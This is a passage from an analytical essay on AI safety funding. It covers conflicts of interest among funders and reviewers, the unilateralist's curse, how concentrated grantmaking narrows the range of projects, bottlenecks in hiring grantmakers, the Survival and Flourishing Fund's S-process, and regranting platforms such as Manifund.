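- These people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.
- Reviewers should have incentives to be candid, so a team whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies wouldn't qualify.

The reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has also had to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

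Under the housemate rule, Karnofsky's living arrangements in 2017 would have disqualified him from reviewing OpenAI. But the rules don't mention donations from Anthropic's staff. A nonprofit that kept donated Anthropic shares would clearly have a financial interest in the company, but one that received cash from employees who had sold their shares might not, even if the gifts paid for most of its work.

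Suppose a reviewer has a budget of $10 million and Anthropic's employees supply 60 percent of it. If a harsh report about Anthropic led to the loss of a quarter of the employees' money, the reviewer would lose $1.5 million. The employees might instead give more, since those who fund AI safety groups may want strict audits. But the reviewer can't be sure of this before publishing, and many of its donors would be colleagues of the people whose work it was about to criticise. Anthropic's matching programme makes the problem larger if employees can direct the matched shares to a reviewer, because the company then supplies three quarters of the gift for longer-serving staff.

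Anthropic could close most of this gap by asking possible reviewers how much they receive from its staff and their families, and excluding any that get more than, for example, 10 percent of their income from them. Gifts made through a pooled fund or donor-advised fund would be harder to trace, but they would also do less harm if the reviewer didn't know who gave them.

### Publications that Coefficient Giving pays

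Some of the main sources on this subject depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of 80,000 Hours and Transformer, and it also funds Asterisk. All three disclose this. Transformer puts the disclosure beside the passage about Coefficient and adds that Longview Philanthropy has given money to Tarbell, Transformer's publisher.

Coefficient's funding hasn't stopped the three publications from running unwelcome material. Transformer reported Elmore's accusation, and Asterisk published Rob Reich's disagreement with Coefficient's chief executive. But readers can't see the articles that editors decided not to commission. Agreement among the three is also weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected publications, because they all have the same reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Coefficient.

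### Which safeguards help

Disclosure lets readers discount a claim, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Open Philanthropy also stopped writing detailed accounts of most grants by default in 2016, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. It explained the OpenAI grant at length largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure, so it might not have done the same for a smaller grant with the same personal ties. Moskovitz wrote that critics use extra information as "additional attack surface", which gives funders a reason to reveal less. Even so, funders should at least publish which kinds of work they won't support. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that people need to know this before they build a career in an area the dominant funder has ruled out.

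Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It works well for individual relationships if someone else is competent to decide. If three grantmakers understand a subject and each has a 30 percent chance of a close tie to the applicant, all three would have a conflict in about 3 percent of cases. With only one such grantmaker, the figure is 30 percent. The 3 percent figure is too low for a small field, where the three probably share friends. Recusal also can't help when the main donor or the whole organisation has the conflict.

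Limiting one donor's share of funding reduces what an organisation stands to lose by disagreeing with that donor, as the $100,000 example showed. The Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety group, went further and for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Few groups can afford to do that. New donors also don't always allow more freedom. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised.

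Pooled funds separate donors from individual decisions, but only if the donors can accept the results. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent organisation that would make its own grants. His team told him that the public would still hold him responsible for those grants, and he agreed. Habryka supported endowments anyway, because they would make funding more diverse even if they didn't protect the donor's reputation. He also thought that a new donor giving more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, since Open Philanthropy's staff might continue to consider Moskovitz's preferences when advising others. Moskovitz thought this was unnecessary and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or dilute his vote. Whichever arrangement donors choose, grantees will depend on whoever runs the fund.

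Multi-year unrestricted grants mainly give a group time. A group with a three-year grant has on average 18 months of funding left, compared with six months for a one-year grant, so it can publish a critical report and still have time to look for another donor if the funder reacts badly. Because the grant is unrestricted, the group can also ignore the funder's advice in the meantime. But a three-year renewal at $2 million a year is worth $6 million, so if criticism adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing it, the expected loss is $300,000. If the funder still holds the criticism against the group when the grant is up for renewal, that loss is no lower than the total over three annual renewals. Long grants therefore protect a group best when it uses the time to find other donors.

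## How few deciders narrow the range of projects and ideas

A funder affects which organisations exist even if it never influences what its grantees say, because every funder rejects some good projects by mistake. When few people make the decisions, or those people think alike, a good project they reject has nowhere else to get funding.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose each funder in a field misses a good project half the time. With one funder, half of the good projects get nothing. With three funders who judge independently, a good project gets nothing only if all three miss it, which happens one time in eight (0.5³).

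Suppose three funders and their shared adviser each have a 50 percent chance of missing a good project. If the funders judge independently, all three miss it 12.5 percent of the time. If they always follow the adviser, they miss it whenever the adviser does, so three funders are no better than one. If they follow the adviser in 80 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest, all three miss it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.125 of the time, or 42.5 percent, which is only slightly better than having one funder.

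AI safety funders often consult the same few experts, and new funders draw on the methods and donors of older ones. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, chooses grants by the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its first donors include Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Its evaluators may well disagree with those of the older funds, but it is not a wholly independent funder.

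### The unilateralist's curse

Independent funders also make it more likely that somebody pays for a harmful project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. If each of N members would wrongly go ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

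1 − (1 − p)^N

If one funder has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one of three such funders, deciding independently, will fund it is 27 percent. The risk rises even if every funder is unselfish and unbiased, because the project goes ahead if the most optimistic one approves it. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

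A funder can protect itself by asking how good a project probably is if nobody else wants to support it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, projects are worth zero on average, and their true values and the funders' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone funder should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, each should require one above 1. The funders could also decide by majority vote.

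If funders were this cautious about every proposal, they would lose much of the benefit of having several funders, because an unusual project would again need approval from people who tend to dislike unusual projects.

### When another funder does more good than harm

With the same error rates, the two effects grow at different speeds:

| Independent funders | Good projects that get money | Harmful projects that get money |
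|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 75 percent | 19 percent |
| 3 | 88 percent | 27 percent |
| 4 | 94 percent | 34 percent |

Adding a second funder gets 25 more of every 100 good projects funded, along with 9 more of every 100 harmful ones. Adding a fourth gets about 6 more of the good ones funded and about 7 more of the harmful ones. If harmful proposals were as common as good ones, and did as much damage as the good ones did good, adding the fourth funder would do slightly more harm than good. If there were ten good proposals for every harmful one, it would do more good than harm unless a harmful project did almost nine times as much damage as a good one did good.

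When a bad grant only wastes money, as with most research salaries, missing good projects is the larger problem. The unilateralist's curse, the risk that a harmful project goes ahead because one of many funders misjudges it, matters more when a mistake is severe and hard to reverse. For instance, one funder can pay for a study showing how to make a virus more dangerous, and nobody can withdraw the results once they are public. In 1974, American microbiologists dealt with a similar problem by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Funders could make such agreements for a short list of dangerous subjects and judge everything else independently.

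Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour people who acted alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, but they accept that more conformity would do harm where people are already too reluctant to act. Grantmakers may be too reluctant already, given evidence from medical research that evaluators mark down very novel proposals.

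Which projects get funded depends on how strict each funder is, as well as on the number of funders. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining fallible reviewers. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it, which has probability p(2 − p) if each reviewer approves with probability p. In a "hierarchy", both must approve, which has probability p². With the error rates above, the polyarchy funds 75 percent of good projects and 19 percent of harmful ones, while the hierarchy funds 25 percent and 1 percent.

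A field can combine multiple funders with multiple approvals. If three funders each require two independent approvals from their own staff, a good project has a 58 percent chance of getting money from at least one of them, and a harmful project has a 3 percent chance. Both figures are better than with a single reviewer, but the process can take six reviews instead of one. The calculation also assumes that colleagues judge independently, and people who share an office probably influence each other's judgments.

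### Which approaches go without money

22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by line of research. Leaving out evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, the funder's technical safety grants fell sharply:

| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
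| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

Evaluations made up 68 percent of the $28 million granted by late October 2024, mostly because of one request for proposals. 22tom classified most grants by title and warns of errors, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain a fall of 83 percent. A single request for proposals from a dominant funder could evidently redirect most of its new money in the field.

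Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this work too much. He added that when his team looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding. This is somewhat reassuring, but a team that searches through its usual contacts may overlook the same people again.

Coefficient Giving has since admitted that it was slow to react as more capable AI models made technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already active, but it was far too small to make up for what the largest funder missed. It has raised only about $30 million in three years, while Open Philanthropy's grants outside evaluations fell by about $51 million a year between 2022 and 2024.

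*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history built on a dataset of 323 events, covers more funders, but its funding figures are less reliable. It lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, despite the many papers on the subject. This probably reflects how the dataset classifies grants more than neglect by funders, since general grants to research groups can pay for interpretability, and AI companies do a lot of it themselves. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, has faded since about 2021 as donors turned to experiments on language models. The grant totals don't show whether donors narrowed the field or were right that the experiments were more promising.

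The same history concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. I doubt this, because the history counts only $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, and Coefficient alone gave more than that in 2025. The history also records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year, many of them small specialist groups. Some are companies funded by investors, who can widen the range of projects but will mostly choose ones that might earn a profit.

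Donors differ in what they want to support. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists off-switches, speed limits on AI development and liability laws among Tallinn's priorities, while the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. A group with an unpopular approach may therefore find a donor, though often only one.

### Which groups and places go without money

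Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of existential-risk grants by country. In 2021, *Democratising Risk* observed that most of the academic field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. This may be because funders mostly find people near their own networks, or because able people moved to where the field already was. Someone could test these explanations by recording where each grantee in Coefficient's database worked before its first grant.

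The evidence on political leaning is more direct. Coefficient Giving itself said some conservative AI policy groups were likely a poor fit for Good Ventures, which became more open to such groups only in October 2025. Nobody has counted the groups that sought funding before then without success, so the dispute between Muehlhauser and Habryka over whether money or good applicants had been scarcer remains open. Most people in AI policy have been left of centre, so a grantmaker who relied on personal contacts would have met few conservative founders either way.

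Several large funders rarely choose from applications, which is another obstacle for newcomers besides the preference for track records. The bulletin says that Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research. Longview Philanthropy works similarly, apart from occasional open calls, and Macroscopic, which plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't answer most proposals. These funders may search well, but someone they have never heard of can do little to get their attention.

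Funders that serve individuals and very new projects are much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund has historically given around $6 million a year, and it was looking for new leaders in 2026. Manifund, a platform where individuals with budgets make their own grants, gave about $3 million in the first half of 2026, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact planned to give about $4 million over the year. At those rates, the three give a total of around $16 million a year, less than 1 percent of the bulletin's forecast of roughly $1.8 billion in giving by AI safety donors in 2026. The true share for newcomers is higher, because this total leaves out other sources such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants of up to $400,000.

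Coefficient closed its programme for people changing careers in September 2026 and moved it to BlueDot, according to Manifund. BlueDot had begun making its own grants that year. Applicants may now get faster answers, but those who could have applied to both organisations now have one chance to find a sympathetic reviewer instead of two.

### Why a policy group's donors affect its influence

A policy group has to persuade people who care who funds it. A legislator's adviser rarely has time to check an unfamiliar group's whole argument, so may look at its donors to guess whose interests it serves. A Republican office could distrust a group that depends on a donor associated with Democrats, and officials in Brussels could take an American-funded group for a foreign lobby. Opponents can also attack the donor instead of answering the argument.

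Coefficient Giving says that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in work such as delivering services. As an invented example, a conservative group might have a 20 percent chance of getting a safety rule into a bill if conservatives fund its work, but a 5 percent chance if Good Ventures does. Both donors' money would pay the same salaries, but a conservative's dollar would do four times as much good. If the group already has conservative donors and a grant from Good Ventures would make its allies suspicious, the extra money could do harm.

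Passing the money through an intermediary wouldn't solve the problem, because the group benefits from donors its audience can identify and trust, and it could lose more trust if a journalist later discovered a hidden donor. For this reason, Coefficient said it typically advised other AI safety donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money.

Such advice can find a group more suitable donors, but as long as those donors follow it, Coefficient's staff are still choosing the groups.

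### Who gets to define the risks

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the range of ideas was too narrow before anyone applied for a grant, because a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that people should explore becoming more than human), total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest total well-being) and strong longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future).

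These beliefs affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would cover a future in which humanity lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. They think few people would call that a catastrophe. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

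Cremer and Kemp connect this to money by listing the technology billionaires and millionaires who have funded the field's institutes, some of whom also advised those institutes. The 2024 edition of *Democratising Risk* adds that the approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks. Cremer and Kemp criticise influential scholars for recommending research on safe AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. They want a more varied group of scholars and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policies. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people. The same reasoning favours independent funders, since people who think differently are less likely to miss the same thing.

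Cremer and Kemp's criticism of Bostrom's definition is persuasive, but their paper doesn't show that donors caused the narrow range of ideas. Bostrom published the definition in 2002, about nine years before Good Ventures existed, so donors more plausibly chose these ideas than created them. Cremer and Kemp also accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, and a donor can support pandemic prevention without any interest in life beyond Earth. Their complaint about delaying AI applies less to donors now that Tallinn wants to restrict its development, though groups that campaign for a pause still struggle to get money from the largest funder.

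Rob Reich's objection would apply even if donors held popular opinions. In the Asterisk discussion, he described big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, which calls for scrutiny more than gratitude. He said anyone can have an idea about schools, but Bill Gates can turn his into a national pilot. Reich thinks donors should pay for long experiments that governments and companies wouldn't attempt, then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work. He sees more danger when donors try to change public policy directly, as many AI safety donors do.

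Alexander Berger replied that large gifts are much like small ones, since both express a person's idea of a better world. He said that demanding a public justification for them would leave too little room for individual freedom. He also argued that elections and markets neglect many people. Children who need a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections or have much money to spend, and people who would move into new housing can't yet vote in the city that blocks it. Future generations would be an even clearer case, although Berger didn't mention them.

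Reich answered that a vision of the good doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies and limited accountability. Berger partly agrees about the subsidies, because he thinks the tax rules for charitable gifts favour the rich.

Berger's argument works well for vaccines and most research, which other people remain free to ignore, but less well for laws that bind everyone. The public's representatives still have to pass any rule that a donor's grantees propose. But donors influence which proposals have lawyers and full-time advocates behind them, and legislators may never see a worked-out version of an option that no donor likes. Additional donors would give legislators more options, but that wouldn't make the process democratic, particularly if most of the new donors got rich from the companies the laws would regulate.

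### The case for concentration

A large funder can employ specialists whom a small one couldn't keep busy. It can also plan across a whole field, for example by paying for a training programme and then for the organisations that will hire its graduates. Coefficient Giving cites as an example its grants to Redwood Research, whose line of work the UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up. Coefficient chose this example itself, so it shows what one funder can achieve but not how often it succeeds. A large funder can still lack expertise, as Open Philanthropy did when it had too few technical grantmakers.

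Concentration also avoids duplicated work. Suppose a field has enough staff for 1,000 reviews a year and more good proposals than it can read. If each proposal gets one review and reviewers miss half of the good ones, the field funds 500. If three funders each review the same proposals, they can cover only 333 and fund about 292 of them. Independent funders who are short of staff would therefore do better to review different proposals, and to reconsider another funder's rejections only when they have reason to doubt its judgement.

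Some projects are also too big for small donors to start. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre on AI policy at Georgetown University. Dozens of small donors would have struggled to agree on such a plan, and few researchers would have left good jobs for a centre funded for only six months.

Large grants also make a funder's mistakes more serious. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding at $43.2 million in 2017, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI. About 70 percent of the largest funder's technical safety funding that year therefore depended on one judgement about one company, and no other donor was giving enough to compensate if that judgement was wrong.

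## Adding more people who decide on grants

A funder can add decision-makers by hiring grantmakers or by letting people outside its staff decide on grants. Either could provide more time to review proposals, so that fewer good ones go unread, or more independent opinions, so that one person's mistake is less likely to leave a good project unfunded. Many arrangements provide only one of these benefits.

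### Why funders leave posts empty

An AI safety grantmaker has to know enough about a subject such as cybersecurity or technology policy to see whether a plan makes sense, and has to judge people well. It is hard to test how well someone judges people in an interview. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for candidates who have hired people who then did well, or who have often introduced people who went on to work well together. Few young applicants have had the chance to do either. Funders are also cautious about hiring because a grantmaker gives away millions of dollars of someone else's money.

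Few organisations train grantmakers. 80,000 Hours names only two options, a philanthropy programme at the charity Ambitious Impact and a fellowship at the AI safety research centre Constellation that has included some projects linked to grantmaking. It mainly advises people to apply for open posts, but warns that most require the kind of knowledge gained from a job or research project in AI safety. Funders therefore recruit many of their grantmakers from the kind of organisation they want to see more of.

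New grantmakers need managers too. Luke Muehlhauser says Coefficient can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced staff to manage them. In an invented example, a good recruit does 600 useful hours of investigation in the first year and 1,200 in the second. A manager spends 300 hours training and supervising the recruit in the first year and 100 in the second. A bad recruit does nothing useful and leaves after a year.

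| Value of a manager's hour | Gain from a good recruit | Loss from a bad one | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a recruit's | 1,400 hours | 300 hours | 18 percent |
| Three times a recruit's | 600 hours | 900 hours | 60 percent |

A funder with very few managers can therefore be right to reject someone who has an even chance of doing the job well. But hiring looks better over a longer period. If a good recruit stays for a third year on the same terms as the second, the required chance of success falls from 60 to about 38 percent, and some of these recruits will become managers themselves. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post told him to hire more managers. That's sensible, but most people who know how to manage grantmakers have been grantmakers themselves, so a funder that hires too few juniors now will probably be short of managers later.

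### Six years' experience and 1,500 applicants

In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott, the critic who named five underfunded organisations, also complained about hiring. He is very probably the blogger Scott Alexander, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists as an evaluator. Julian Hazell had once told him that funders needed fairly senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. If so, Scott said, funders should say this in their job advertisements, because otherwise thousands of clever people would waste effort on hopeless applications. He had stopped urging his friends to apply for such jobs.

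Muehlhauser disagreed with the six-year figure. He said that specialist posts, such as one for an expert on China, need experience, but that four members of his own team, including Hazell and Catherine Brewer, had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school. All four directed a lot of money within 18 months. Hazell replied that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior either. His view was that senior people were scarcer, and that many bright applicants lacked other qualities the job needs.

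The argument became more heated when an applicant posted a rejection email in which Coefficient said that over 1,500 people had applied. Muehlhauser's post had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". One commenter accused the field of playing status games and suspected that Coefficient wanted to advertise a low acceptance rate. A more ordinary explanation is that many people applied after the post appeared, or that the team had been short of strong applications.

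Posts can be hard to fill even with 1,500 applicants. If 2 percent of them would do the job well, that is 30 people. A test that passes 80 percent of those 30 and 5 percent of everyone else would let through 24 good candidates and about 74 unsuitable ones. Picking at random from this group would give about a 25 percent chance of success, which is too low for a funder whose managers are very busy. Further tests would help, but the same managers would have to design and mark them.

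This doesn't show that Coefficient has set its standard in the right place. It often ends a hiring round with fewer recruits than it planned. If each unfilled position is as great a loss as Muehlhauser says, Coefficient should be willing to take more risks in hiring. It could give one-year contracts to some candidates who fall just below its standard. An evaluator could later compare their grants with those of regular hires, without knowing who made which.

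Scott's practical complaint also still holds after the correction about six years. According to the rejection email, successful candidates tended to have "meaningful prior exposure" to AI safety, biosecurity or a nearby field. A bright graduate without that exposure probably has little chance, and recruiters could say so in one line of an advertisement.

Other commenters suggested recruiting good forecasters, paying outside experts to review grants part-time, and letting promising applicants start by making very small grants. Small grants would give people practice, but they are a slow way to measure judgement. If half of a beginner's 20 grants succeed, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 40 percent one.

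### Reich's trilemma

New donors could set up their own foundations and hire staff, but Rob Reich thinks most of them won't want to. In the discussion published by Asterisk, he said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley look at old foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller and dread ending up with a thousand employees and a building that fills a New York block. He described a trilemma in which a donor can usually have only two of effective giving, fast spending and a small staff.

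The difficulty of the trilemma depends on grant size. A donor giving away $1 billion over ten years must spend $100 million a year. If each grantmaker can make eight grants a year, as in the earlier invented field, the donor needs 63 grantmakers for grants of $200,000, 13 for grants of $1 million, and only one or two for grants of $10 million. A small staff can spend quickly by making very large grants, but this excludes most new projects and nearly all individuals.

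The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough figures for the staff that funders have working on AI safety:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Full-time staff | Giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

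The OpenAI Foundation's two people can't investigate $250 million of small grants. They will have to hire, make very large grants or rely on other people's evaluations.

Reich proposes that donors give through an organisation that employs its own grantmakers, such as Coefficient, Blue Meridian or Jennifer Pahlka's fund for reforming government. But if those grantmakers are already fully occupied, an extra $100 million will sit in the organisation's account instead of the donor's. The donor also gives up much of the control over how the money is spent.

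For donors who can't decide where to give, Reich suggests GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people and can use large sums with little further investigation. Donors concerned with existential risk have no similar option.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund borrows evaluators for a few months at a time. Its method, the S-process (S for "simulation"), is the work of Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The evaluators are called recommenders, and the donors are called funders. The account by Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) of a round with six recommenders and two funders gives the main steps:

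1. Each recommender says how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more.
2. Software gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, it assigns some money to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most, given what the applicant has already received.
3. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, then talk and revise their figures.
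4. The funders say how much they value letting each recommender direct more money, which determines how much each one controls.
5. The software recalculates the grants, and the funders make the final decisions.

Suppose two invented recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide in steps of $100,000 between a research lab, a training course and a policy group. They give each applicant's first and second $100,000 these values:

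| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10, then 8 | 4, then 2 |
| Course | 9, then 4 | 7, then 5 |
| Policy group | 0, then 0 | 8, then 6 |

With equal weights, Ana goes first and gives the lab $100,000, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives the policy group $100,000, which he values at 8. Ana values the course's first $100,000 at 9 and the lab's second at 8, so she funds the course. Ben would have funded the course too, but it already has its first $100,000. He values its second at 5 and the policy group's second at 6, so he gives the policy group another $100,000.

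If the funder trusts Ana more and gives her three of the four turns, the result changes. It would change again if the software averaged their values and always funded the highest:

| Method | Lab | Course | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Three turns for Ana, one for Ben | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average of both | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

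With equal turns, the policy group gets half the money even though Ana thinks it's worthless. The fund intended this result when it designed the S-process, which favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. That gives unusual ideas a much better chance than a vote would.

It also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, because the software would treat Ana's zero the same way if she thought the policy group was dangerous. She could try to persuade Ben or the funder, and in the 2023 round she could also have put a public mark of disagreement beside the grant. Two recommenders put that mark beside a 2025 recommendation of $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which stayed on the list.

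Ana can also gain by pretending not to care about the course. She then spends her second turn on the lab, and Ben pays for the course because he values it at 7 and the policy group's second $100,000 at 6. Ana gets everything she got before plus another $100,000 for the lab. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says that gaming the process this way is possible but would be obvious to the others. That may well be enough to deter it in a group of six who talk regularly and want an invitation to the next round, but it would be a weaker safeguard among dozens of strangers.

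### What the S-process has produced

Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round and recommended $34.3 million of Tallinn's money, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six were on the main track, three concentrated on freedom and three on fairness. The fund had expected the freedom group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the group directed $14 million, or about $4.7 million per person. The fairness group directed $1.8 million, or $600,000 per person. Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders presumably explains much of the difference. The S-process therefore brings in independent judgement, but the donor decides how much weight to give it.

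That year the fund also added an imaginary thirteenth recommender, whose values were the average of everyone else's, and allocated $3.6 million according to those values. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, so apparently many recommenders liked it but few put it first. It could easily have received much less under turn-taking alone.

Borrowed evaluators add only a little time for reviewing applications. The fund expects each recommender to spend 30 hours on a round. In 2026, each had over 200 applications to consider after a first screening, or about nine minutes per application. If all twelve recommenders in the main round worked exactly 30 hours, an average application would get about 1.8 hours in total. Mowshowitz wrote that in 2026 "the process was clearly breaking down", partly because it made everyone look at every application more than once. Better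 software and AI tools helped, but not enough to keep up with the growth in applications.

The process is also slow. A round takes six to eight months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets trusted people, called speculators, make smaller grants in the meantime. Most organisations receive these within a month of approval. Speculators also largely decide which applications reach the recommenders, since over 95 percent of those that did in past rounds had already won a speculation grant.

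People who know a small field well enough to judge it often work in it. Nate Soares, one of the six main-track recommenders in 2025, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the round recommended $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main track, so the published figures give no sign that he steered money to his employer. But recommenders discuss applications with each other, and outsiders can't check the ties of the three recommenders, out of twelve, who were anonymous. The fund could keep the names secret and still publish how many recommenders stayed out of each decision because of a conflict.

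Tallinn's money doesn't cover everything the recommenders would support. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists additional recommendations for other donors. This lets the recommenders' evaluations guide more money with almost no extra work. A donor who follows the list adds money to the field but doesn't add another opinion about which grants to make.

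### Regranting

Regranting gives individuals a budget to grant to others at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund tried it on a large scale before FTX collapsed, alongside an open call and grants that its own staff arranged. In June 2022, the fund reported that it had made 262 grants. Regranting had produced 168 of them, the open call had produced 69 from more than 1,700 applications, and the staff had arranged the other 25. Given how much of their time each took, the staff were more encouraged by regranting than by the open call. But they were judging after only four months, when few grants could have shown results, and the fund closed before they could find out whether they were right.

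Manifund is the main example in AI safety. It made 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time member of staff, by the bulletin's count, while Coefficient made 226 public AI safety grants. The comparison overstates Manifund's efficiency, because its staff count excludes regrantors' hours and its average grant was about $26,000, compared with nearly $1.8 million at Coefficient. But it shows that a tiny organisation can handle many small grants if other people make the decisions.

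Regrantors save the most time when they already know the applicant. In the earlier example, a new project's $200,000 request took 60 hours to investigate and yielded about $6,700 of surplus an hour. A regrantor who has worked with the applicant might need only five hours, which would raise the surplus to $80,000 an hour, competitive with many large renewals. Regrantors can therefore make the small, early grants that a busy funder keeps postponing, such as the five weeks' pay that preceded Eleos AI.

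Adding regrantors helps less for applicants whom no regrantor knows. If a funder picks 20 regrantors from the same few offices in Berkeley, they will have spare time but know mostly the same people. A funder that wants to reach new people has to choose regrantors in other countries and professions, and it will know less about how good their judgement is.

Knowing grantees personally also creates conflicts of interest, since the people a regrantor knows best include friends and former colleagues. Manifund makes its grants public, which at least lets others notice suspicious ones. A funder could also require a second person to approve a grant when the regrantor and grantee have lived or worked together.

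Some programmes adjust a regrantor's budget according to what later evaluators think of their grants. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) gives the example of a regrantor on his platform who immediately grants a project $10,000. If the next funding round allocates money to that project, the $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. A regrantor who starts with $100,000, spends the full budget each round and recovers half will have $25,000 after two rounds, while one who recovers 90 percent will have $81,000.

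Refilling regrantors' budgets when evaluators like their grants is quick and cheap, and it gives projects money before the round has finished. But it rewards regrantors for predicting what evaluators will like. A regrantor who keeps finding good projects that the evaluators misjudge will run out of money, even though a field with too few independent opinions needs such people. Funders can correct this by also topping up budgets when an old grant turns out well, provided they're willing to wait a year or two to see the results.

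### Independent and pooled funds

An independent fund has its own evaluators and makes its own decisions, so it can add both staff time and judgement, but its capacity is often limited because it has very few people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists one full-time staff member at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. The bulletin also says the fund was in a transitional period in 2026 and its grants might be delayed.

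The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have been short of time for years. In *December 2021* (2021), they said they were writing shorter explanations because they had more grants and limited time, and that they expected to explain most future grants in a single sentence. By 2026 the fund hadn't published a payout report for a long time. Cutting explanations is an understandable way to save time, but applicants and donors learn less about how the fund decides, and new grantmakers have fewer examples to study.

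Funds that look separate may share decision-makers. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund and is managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Each fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, where Parikh is also an evaluator. The two funds may well reach different decisions through different staff, but an applicant rejected by one can't count on a completely independent opinion from the other.

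Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants programme that covers many causes. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that it received 654 applications and made 42 grants. Alexander told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas, but that the programme sometimes didn't have enough money, couldn't evaluate the idea deeply enough, or had a complicated conflict of interest. A new fund can thus have the same shortage of evaluators that it might have relieved.

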